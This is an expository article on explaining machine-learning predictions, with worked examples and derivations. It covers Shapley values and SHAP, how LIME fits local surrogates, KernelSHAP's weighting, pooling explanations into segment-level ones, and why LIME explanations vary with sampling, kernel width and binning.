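# Pooling explanations of single predictions into explanations of data segments, compared with LIME

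## Attributions, segments and the three scopes of explanation

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that measure how much each feature contributed to one of the model's outputs. Analysts use attributions on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. For example, a bank may want to know which entries on a form lowered a credit score. Most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time. Pooling their results over a segment, a group of similar inputs, shows how the model behaves under one set of conditions. LIME, among the most widely used methods for explaining single predictions, instead perturbs one input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

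In what follows the model is a function $f$. It takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number, which may be a price, a count or a probability. LIME and the general-purpose Shapley methods only need to feed $f$ inputs and record the outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form:

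$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a starting value and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The form alone does not determine these values, since infinitely many lists of numbers add up to the same total. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, selects one list using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

### Shapley values

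Suppose $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed in random order. So a SHAP value is a feature's average effect on the prediction over all orders in which features can be revealed. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes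 $v$ gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares. Exact calculation requires evaluating $2^d$ sets, and Sarpong and Commey put its practical limit at about 20 features, though faster exact algorithms exist for tree models.

Most models cannot accept an input with blanks in it, so "unknown" needs a definition. The usual one fills the blanks from background data, a set of reference inputs $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(m)}$, and averages the results:

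$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{-S}\bigr)$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and all the others take theirs from the background input. The background is typically the training set or a sample of it, according to *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). $v$ is the average background prediction when $S$ is empty and $f(x)$ when $S$ contains every feature. The SHAP values therefore sum to $f(x)$ minus the average background prediction, a property called efficiency.

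### A calculation by hand

Take a toy model of hourly bicycle rentals with two features: the temperature $x_1$ in degrees, and $x_2$, which is 1 at the weekend and 0 on a working day. The additive version is

$$f(x) = 40 + 2x_1 + 30x_2$$

The background holds four inputs: a 10-degree and a 20-degree working day, and a 10-degree and a 20-degree weekend day. The input to explain is a weekend day at 25 degrees. A second version of the model adds a product term, $4x_1x_2$, so that warmth matters more at the weekend. The expected outputs are:

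| Known about the input | Additive model | With the product term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 115 |
| Temperature only | 105 | 155 |
| Weekend only | 100 | 160 |
| Both | 120 | 220 |

In the additive model, the order makes no difference. Temperature adds 20 whether it comes first (85 to 105) or second (100 to 120), and the weekend adds 15 either way. These are the SHAP values, and they sum to 35, which is 120 minus 85. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is to multiply each feature's weight by the difference between its value and its background average. Here that gives $2 \times (25 - 15) = 20$ for temperature and $30 \times (1 - 0.5) = 15$ for the weekend.

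With the product term, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. Temperature adds 40 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, while the weekend adds 45 first and 65 second. Averaging the two orders gives 50 for temperature and 55 for the weekend, and their sum of 105 again matches the gap between 220 and 115. The difference of 20 between the two orders is the interaction, the part of the output that no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce. Formally, feature $j$ takes part in no interaction when $f$ is the sum of a function of $x_j$ alone and a function of all the other features (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*).

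SHAP values have no separate entry for interactions. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, prove that SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so temperature's 50 is a main effect of 40 plus half of the interaction of 20. These two parts can cancel. In their example the function is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. At the input $(1, -0.7)$ the first feature has a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero and a reader would wrongly conclude that the feature did nothing.

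The choice of background matters just as much. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds up four features, applied to the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. Against an all-zero background, the linear shortcut gives the features attributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 points from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10, whose average is near 5, it gives roughly −4, −3, −2 and −1. Both answers are valid. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that an attribution always contrasts one input with a set of reference inputs, and that the analyst should choose the set to fit the question.

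The attributions also depend on how the calculation fills in the unknown features. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every male applicant and uses nothing else, on data where all the good lifters are men. If the calculation draws the unknown features only from background cases that match the known ones (a conditional draw), being a good lifter becomes evidence of being male, and "good lifter" and "male" each get 0.05. If it draws them regardless of what is known (an unconditional draw), "male" gets 0.10 and "good lifter" gets nothing, which correctly reflects that the model uses only sex. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional draw, but their general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, uses the unconditional one by default, as does the rental calculation above.

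### Curves for one input and for all of them

An attribution describes the model's output at the input's actual values. To see what would happen at other values, an analyst can vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For input $i$ and feature $j$ it is the function

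$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(z) = f\bigl(z,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

where $z$ runs over the range of feature $j$. The older partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of the ICE curves over all $n$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(z,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

If feature $j$ doesn't interact with other features, the ICE curves are parallel and averaging them loses only their differences in height. Otherwise, averaging can lose much more. In the rental model with the product term, the ICE curve for temperature rises by 2 rentals per degree on every working day and by 6 on every weekend day. The partial dependence curve rises by 4 rentals per degree, which doesn't match the effect on any day.

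Goldstein and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with 1,000 observations. The outcome changes with a feature $X_2$ at a slope of −5 when a third feature is negative and +5 otherwise. They trained a gradient-boosting model (an ensemble of small decision trees) on the data. Its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, which suggests that the feature is irrelevant, but the curves for individual observations sloped clearly up or down.

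The same effect appears in real data. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on hourly rentals from a bicycle-sharing scheme. Its hourly predictions show two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days, and the overall average blends the two shapes. One average curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and splitting the curves for hour and temperature by condition raised this to 90.2%.

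Both kinds of curve have the same weakness as the unconditional SHAP calculation, because they require predictions for combinations of values that may never occur. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) gives the example of health records, where a curve for height requires predictions for children six feet tall.

### Instance, segment, whole dataset

An instance-level explanation, which many papers call a local explanation, covers one prediction. A global explanation, such as a partial dependence curve, covers the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. A segment-level explanation gives one explanation for all the inputs in a segment, for example "at weekends, each extra degree adds 6 rentals".

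The curves above show the problem with global explanations, which Herbinger and colleagues call aggregation bias. Instance-level explanations avoid it, but there are too many of them to read. The bicycle data contain 17,379 hourly records and the network uses 11 features, so a full set of attributions would contain 191,169 numbers. Britton points out that nobody could realistically debug a model from LIME explanations of 10 random records out of 100,000, because they don't show how far each one applies. Grouping explanations is plausible because many of them are redundant. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) found that similar inputs often have similar explanations where the model is smooth, and that one explanation frequently serves several inputs about equally well.

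An instance-level explanation can also depend on how the model treats other segments. On a 25-degree working day, the rental model with the product term gives temperature a SHAP value of 30. Yet on working days the model adds only 2 rentals per degree, which makes 20 over the 10 degrees above the background average. The other 10 come from the model's behavior on weekends, because half of the calculation treats the type of day as unknown. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove a general version for models made of different linear rules in different parts of the input space. In their simplest case, a switch feature decides whether the model uses features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4. When the model uses features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4 still receive attributions. They count this as a failure of the method. On Merrick and Taly's reading, the SHAP value in the rental example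 correctly measures how this day compares with days of all kinds, but that is the wrong comparison for someone who wants to know how the model treats working days.

A segment, in the sense used for pooling, is a group of whole inputs, such as customers, patients or hours of the day. "Cohort", "region" and "subgroup" mean nearly the same thing, though a region is a part of the input space and a cohort is the set of data points that fall in it. Work on images and time series also uses "segment" to mean a piece of one input. LIME, for instance, divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels, and scores each patch. A stretch of a time series can play the same role.

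*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) describes two ways to explain a patient subgroup. An analyst can treat the subgroup as a small population and apply a global method to it, or explain each patient separately and then group the results. Amoukou and Brunel apply a global method inside each segment. The most common way to group individual explanations is to average SHAP values.

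### Three qualities to trade

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. *Shapley in Context* (2026) separates it from plausibility. An explanation with high fidelity can still strike an expert as absurd if the model itself is absurd. Tests of fidelity measure the match differently. One common test perturbs the input and compares the change in output with what the attributions predict. Another keeps only the top-ranked features and checks that the prediction stays about the same, and a third deletes those features and checks that the prediction changes sharply. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one method has higher fidelity than another therefore means little unless the reader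 knows which test it is based on.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the procedure or alters the data slightly. With segments, the grouping can also change, so *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the stability of the segments and of their explanations separately.

Interpretability is how easily a person can understand an explanation and use it to predict the model's behavior. It is the hardest of the three to measure without human subjects, so researchers often use counts instead. Meng and colleagues, for example, measure conciseness by the number of segments.

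The number of segments also shows the trade-off most clearly. A single segment gives a short, global explanation that is prone to aggregation bias, while one segment per input gives a complete set of instance-level explanations, too many for anyone to read. Stability is less clearly related to the number of segments. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not reduce its fidelity as measured by the perturbation test. They see the real conflict as one between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood of that point.

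## How LIME explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier or regression model. A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to linear near one input. LIME therefore fits a linear surrogate model to perturbed copies of the input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

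### The algorithm

Once the analyst has chosen an input $x$, LIME describes it in terms a person can understand, using a list $x'$ of ones and zeros. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so for text LIME instead records whether each word is present (one) or absent (zero). A document contains all of its own words, so its list is all ones.

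LIME then perturbs the input by switching some of the ones to zero. For each perturbation it picks at random how many ones to keep, and then which. The resulting list $z'$ corresponds to an actual input $z$, such as the document with some words deleted. LIME feeds $z$ to the model, records $f(z)$, and gives the perturbation a weight from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

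Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A perturbation at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02.

What remains is a regression. From a family $G$ of simple models, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The sum is the weighted squared error of the surrogate, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on its complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates, with a penalty that is zero for up to $K$ nonzero coefficients and infinite for more. Finding the exact minimum under this penalty is intractable, so they pick $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit those $K$ by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest from 5,000 perturbations took under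 three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. In LIME's explanation of one prediction, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation helped show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which its accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection did not reveal.

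Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. First, the readable description may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear surrogate will fit. An analyst can at least detect a bad fit by measuring the surrogate's error on the perturbations.

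### Text, images and tables

What a one or a zero stands for depends on the kind of data. LIME's public software has these defaults, with the kernel written as $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, so that widths from here on are values of $\nu$:

| Data | Readable feature | How LIME switches it off | Perturbations | Width $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A distinct word | Deletes every occurrence | 5,000 | 0.25 |
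| Images | A superpixel | Fills it with its mean colour | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Tables | "The value is in the same bin as $x_j$" | Draws a value from another bin | 5,000 | $\sqrt{0.75d}$ |

For text, the software uses the angle between two lists of ones and zeros to measure the distance between them. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight then depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words deleted, and equals $\exp(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width. At the default width, a document has a weight of 0.98 after losing a tenth of its distinct words and 0.50 after losing half, so the "neighbourhood" of a document includes a lot of text with many words missing.

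LIME uses the same kernel for images, but it switches each superpixel off independently with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked with photographs that the software split into about 60 superpixels on average. With 60 superpixels, nearly every perturbed image has between 22 and 38 of them replaced, and practically none of the 1,000 perturbed images looks much like the original. The explanation also depends on how the software divides the image. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, used five segmentation algorithms to explain one classifier's predictions for a picture of a dog playing a guitar, and the highlighted areas changed with the algorithm.

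Tabular data needs extra steps, because a number such as a temperature has no natural "off" state. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. The software splits each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For every perturbation, it picks one of each feature's four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It draws each feature separately, so the perturbations don't reflect any correlation between features. The readable feature is 1 if the drawn value lands in the same bin as $x_j$ and 0 otherwise.

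A sample's weight depends only on how many of its features have changed bin. A value just across a bin edge therefore counts as a change, while a value at the far end of the same bin does not. The output is a line such as "temperature above 20: +35", where +35 applies to the whole bin, not to each degree.

### What the coefficients estimate

The mathematics is clearest without bins. Suppose LIME perturbs numerical features directly, by adding independent normal noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each, and weights the results by ordinary Euclidean distance. Multiplying the bell curve of the noise by the kernel gives a narrower bell curve with variance $s^2$, where

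$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\nu^2}$$

With enough perturbations and no penalty, the weighted regression gives the same answer as an unweighted one on noise of variance $s^2$. So $s$ is the effective radius of the neighbourhood, and it depends on how the analyst perturbs as well as on the kernel width. The coefficient of feature $j$ is the covariance between its noise $u_j$ and the output, divided by $s^2$. Integration by parts turns this into

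$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+u)\right]$$

which is the model's slope averaged over the neighbourhood.

Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$. The perturbed output is

$$(1+u_1)(2+u_2) = 2 + 2u_1 + u_2 + u_1u_2$$

The last term is uncorrelated with $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the regression leaves it in the error, and the slopes are 2 and 1 at any width. The interaction affects only how well the surrogate fits. The surrogate explains $5/(5+s^2)$ of the variance in the outputs, which is 99.8% when $s = 0.1$, 83% when $s = 1$ and 36% when $s = 3$.

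For $f = x^3$ the width matters a great deal. The perturbed output is $x^3 + 3x^2u + 3xu^2 + u^3$. The covariance of $u$ with itself is $s^2$, with $u^2$ it is 0, and with $u^3$ it is $3s^4$. Dividing by $s^2$ gives a slope of

$$3x^2 + 3s^2$$

At $x = 0$ the slope is 3 when $s = 1$ and 0.03 when $s = 0.1$, though the derivative is 0. Both slopes are correct averages over a curve that is flat at zero and climbs on either side. The quality of the fit doesn't help in choosing between them, because at $x = 0$ the best line accounts for 60% of the variance at every width. A reader therefore needs to know $s$ to interpret a coefficient of 3. More generally, Sarpong and Commey argue that the distribution of perturbations defines which neighbourhood counts as local, and they ask researchers to report this distribution along with the attributions.

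### Theorems for tables, text and images

The default software works with ones and zeros, so its coefficients are not average slopes. Damien Garreau and two co-authors have worked out what they are instead, beginning with a simplified version for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, assume a linear model, normally distributed perturbations, quartile bins, weights based on Euclidean distance, and no penalty. If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $a_j$, their formula for the coefficient amounts to

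$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over perturbations in the same bin as $x_j$, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average over all the others. The coefficient is proportional to the model's slope, and a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero.

The bracketed term can distort the coefficients. In a test of the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ on inputs with ten features, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the model is equally sensitive to both. The other eight coefficients were close to zero. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished as well, because changing the width moves the centre of the weighted perturbations. When that centre falls in the middle of the bin, the perturbations below the bin balance those above it, $m_{\text{in}}$ equals $m_{\text{out}}$, and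 an important feature disappears from the explanation.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers the default software and almost any model. Garreau and von Luxburg need only assume that the features are continuous, that the model's output is bounded, that the input lies within the range of the training data, and that there is no penalty. (The software does apply a mild one by default, but with 5,000 perturbations it makes virtually no difference.) For a wide kernel, their result reduces to

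$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the bin of } x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in another bin}]$$

"Temperature above 20: +35" means the model's average output is 35 higher for perturbations in the top temperature bin than in the other three bins, with all other features drawn at random.

Under the default weights, the width doesn't affect the coefficients LIME computes for a linear model, but the number of bins can make a feature's coefficient zero. Suppose the training values run evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the average value is 2.5 in the input's own bin and −0.83 in the others, so the coefficient is $3.33a_j$. With five bins, the input falls in the central one and both averages are zero, so the coefficient is zero whatever the value of $a_j$. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with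 ten features, and going from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients to nearly zero.

For nonlinear models the width matters again. For a smooth regression model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied, and all coefficients approach zero as the width approaches zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for this reason and consider the default width for tables satisfactory. Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied with the default for text. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

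LIME's results for simple text models are reassuring. If the model only detects whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed linear models that run on TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. For these models, each word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF score. They derived this result for an infinitely wide kernel and documents in which no single word dominates, and it closely matched 100 runs at the default kernel width.

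For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when the model is linear, with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, the coefficient of a superpixel $J$ is

$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

at any width, where $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement colour. This is the same as the linear shortcut for SHAP values, with the replacement image as the background. It also exposes a blind spot. Filling a patch of uniform colour with its mean colour changes nothing, so the patch gets zero however much the model relies on it.

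They then compared LIME on real neural networks with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's derivatives along a straight path from the replacement image to the original. On sets of 1,000 images, they took the five highest-scoring patches under each method and divided the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the large InceptionV3 network, against about 0.05 for a random choice. LIME coefficients can therefore be read as averaged derivatives for simple smooth models, but only loosely for complicated ones.

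All these formulas describe the limit of very many perturbations. The image theorem's worst-case bound on the number needed grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, a factor of about $10^{27}$ at the default width. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments nevertheless agree with the theory at 1,000 perturbations. *GLIME* (2023) derives a similarly steep bound, and LIME's coefficients do vary from run to run at realistic sample sizes.

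### KernelSHAP is the same regression with other weights

LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the same regression return Shapley values, and they found a single answer. Let "off" mean that a feature takes its values from the background data, drop the penalty, and keep the squared error. If a perturbation has $|z'|$ of the $M$ features switched on, its weight must be

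$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

According to *shapr* (2025), the regression form of the Shapley value goes back to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau in 1988. The regression gives infinite weight to two cases, one with no features on and one with all of them on. This forces the surrogate to match the average background prediction in the first case and $f(x)$ in the second, which is the efficiency property. Programs either solve for two of the unknowns beforehand or replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

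The bicycle-rental model with the product term makes this concrete. For the 25-degree weekend day, the expected outputs were 115 with nothing known, 155 with the temperature, 160 with the weekend and 220 with both. The infinite weights fix the starting value at 115 and the sum of the two attributions at 105. The two remaining perturbations have equal weights, so the regression minimises

$$(40 - \phi_1)^2 + (45 - \phi_2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 = 105$$

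The single-feature effects of 40 and 45 fall 20 short of the total. With equal weights the cheapest way to make up the difference is to add 10 to each, giving 50 and 55, the SHAP values found earlier by averaging over orders. Fitting the same four outputs with an exponential kernel, in which each feature switched off multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$, gives something else:

| Kernel | Temperature | Weekend | Surrogate's output for this day |
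|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, infinitely wide | 50.0 | 55.0 | 215.0 |
| Exponential, $\nu = 1$ | 52.4 | 57.4 | 217.1 |
| Exponential, $\nu = 0.5$ | 57.6 | 62.6 | 219.7 |
| Shapley | 50.0 | 55.0 | 220.0 |

As the exponential kernel narrows, each feature's share of the interaction of 20 rises from half towards the whole, so the interaction ends up counted twice. The intercept offsets the excess, but the surrogate still doesn't match the model's output of 220. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reported the same kind of difference on real models, with the two kernels dividing nonlinear effects among the features differently.

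With more than two features, even an infinitely wide exponential kernel no longer gives Shapley values. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a model that outputs 1 if it detects a certain shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers $p$ superpixels and replacing any one of them hides it, a wide kernel gives each a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. For four superpixels, the coefficients are 1/8 each and sum to 1/2, although the output rose from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are 1/4 each, which sum to 1. Weighting all perturbations equally gives a different quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features rather than over all orderings of the features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats such cases as one family, in which each choice of weights gives a known set of coefficients.

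KernelSHAP thus satisfies efficiency and no longer needs a kernel width, the setting that made LIME's coefficients shrink, vanish or change sign. The analyst still has to choose the background data. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the equivalence with Shapley values is exact only when the regression includes all $2^M$ perturbations. With many features, the program has to sample them, so the result is an approximation.

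The Shapley weights also drop LIME's rule that perturbations closer to $x$ count more. With 15 features, a perturbation that keeps only one of the original values has the same weight as one that keeps 14, 0.067, while one that keeps seven has a weight of 0.00004. A SHAP value compares $x$ with the background, whereas a LIME coefficient describes the model around $x$, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

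### How far one explanation reaches

A LIME coefficient estimates how much the model's output changes with a feature over perturbations of one input, given how those perturbations are generated and the kernel that weights them. It doesn't show how far from the input that estimate holds. For $f = x_1x_2$, the slope of $x_1$ is 2 at the input $(1, 2)$ and −2 at $(1, -2)$, but the explanation of the first input doesn't show that the slope changes sign at the second. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that features important near one input may not matter to the model overall, and they added a procedure that selects a few varied cases for a person to inspect.

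The analyst sets the kernel width without reference to where the model's behaviour changes, so the width doesn't show how far from the instance the explanation holds. The surrogate's error is more informative because it measures how well a line fits the neighbourhood on average, but it doesn't locate the point where the line stops fitting.

The bins in the tabular version are easier to misread. Their edges are quartiles of the training data, and the regression uses perturbations from every bin, so "temperature above 20" is not the range over which the explanation holds. Garreau and von Luxburg show that any two inputs whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model behaves differently on them. Each combination of bins forms a box that is in a sense already a segment, though it is drawn without regard to the model. The boxes are also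 too small to summarise much, since 11 numerical features with four bins each make about 4.2 million of them.

A neighbourhood can also include points where the model behaves differently. On their model with a switch feature, Amoukou and Brunel found that LIME credits unused features, just as SHAP values do. The same problem occurs when LIME explains the rental model's prediction for a working day. If LIME perturbs the type of day along with the temperature, half of its perturbations are weekend days, and with a very wide kernel the temperature slope is 4 rentals per degree, as in the partial dependence curve. To get the working-day slope of 2, the analyst has to hold the type of day fixed, which requires knowing in advance that it matters.

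## Why LIME explanations vary, and the repairs proposed

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input with the same settings can give different explanations. Explanations also vary with the kernel width, tiny changes to the input, and the model's output on perturbed inputs that don't resemble real data. Adding perturbations fixes only the variation between runs. Most repairs proposed since 2019 address only one of these problems.

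### Two runs on one input

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The model was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 perturbations and kept five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

The usual measure of such overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either:

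$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of five features that share four have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. Over 20 runs on a breast cancer case, the average index was 0.59 for the top five features, 1 for the top two and 0.61 for the single top feature. The same two features led in every run, but their order varied. The 0.61 is consistent with one of them ranking first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

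Results were much worse for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For two patients, the top-five index was 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs typically shared one or two of their five features. The type of model matters even on small tables. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets, with 5,000 perturbations per run. The average Jaccard distance, which is one minus the index, was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks.

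The Jaccard index ignores the size of the coefficients. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) therefore uses two indices, each from 0 to 1. Across repeated runs, the variables stability index compares the selected features, and the coefficients stability index tests whether each feature's coefficients are statistically equal.

KernelSHAP varies between runs for the same reason. With 15 features, a full regression uses 32,766 perturbations besides the two with infinite weight, but most programs try only a small fraction of them. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explained one input from a dataset of dry beans 20 times, with 200 perturbations and four features each time, and got a Jaccard score of 0.74.

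Kelodjou and colleagues trace the variation to the order in which the program chooses perturbations. The program starts with layer 1, where exactly one feature is on or exactly one is off, then moves to layer 2, with two on or two off, and so on. It eventually stops listing whole layers and draws at random from all the rest. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 perturbations, it lists the 240 in the first two layers and draws the other 960 from the remaining five. Kelodjou and colleagues instead fill layer 3, which has 910 members, and draw only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. When the budget exactly fills whole layers, nothing is random and the score is 1. With their change, the surrogate fitted the model about as well as before.

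They also tried layer 1 alone, which needs only 30 perturbations for 15 features. Each feature gets the average of its effects when it joins first and when it joins last, plus a correction, the same for every feature, that makes the total right. These values never vary between runs, but they are not SHAP values. In eight of the 15 combinations of dataset and model, the values explained on average more than 90% of the variance in the exact SHAP values. In the worst case, a support vector machine on the bean data, the values did slightly worse than giving every feature the same value.

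### What more perturbations cannot settle

The effect of the kernel width is not noise. For $f = x^3$ at $x = 0$, LIME with normal noise gives a slope of $3s^2$, where $s$ is the effective radius of the neighbourhood. If the program draws $n$ perturbations directly from that neighbourhood, the slope has a standard error of about $6.5s^2/\sqrt{n}$:

| Effective radius $s$ | 1,000 perturbations | 100,000 perturbations |
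|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.750 ± 0.005 |
| 1 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 3.00 ± 0.02 |
| 2 | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 12.00 ± 0.08 |

Using a hundred times as many perturbations makes each slope ten times as precise, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between 0.75 and 12. Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images that the coefficients approach a fixed limit as perturbations are added, but this limit depends on how the analyst defined the neighbourhood.

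Visani and colleagues measured the effect of kernel width using a curve with one feature. As the kernel widened, the coefficients varied less from run to run, but $R^2$, the share of the model's variance that the surrogate explains, fell. Stability can therefore come from using a large neighbourhood that the surrogate fits poorly. *BayLIME* (2020) advises only trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as unsettled.

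### Near-identical inputs

An explanation that is perfectly repeatable may still change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$, the estimate is

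$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small radius. Finding the maximum takes a search, with a new explanation at every step, and for LIME and SHAP the search could afford only 40 steps per input. There is no ideal value, so the estimate serves mainly to compare methods.

LIME and SHAP explanations hardly changed between neighbouring points for a linear classifier, but varied considerably for a small neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added noise to images of handwritten digits. The noise barely changed the predicted probability, but it changed the explanations from every method, and LIME's were among the worst affected.

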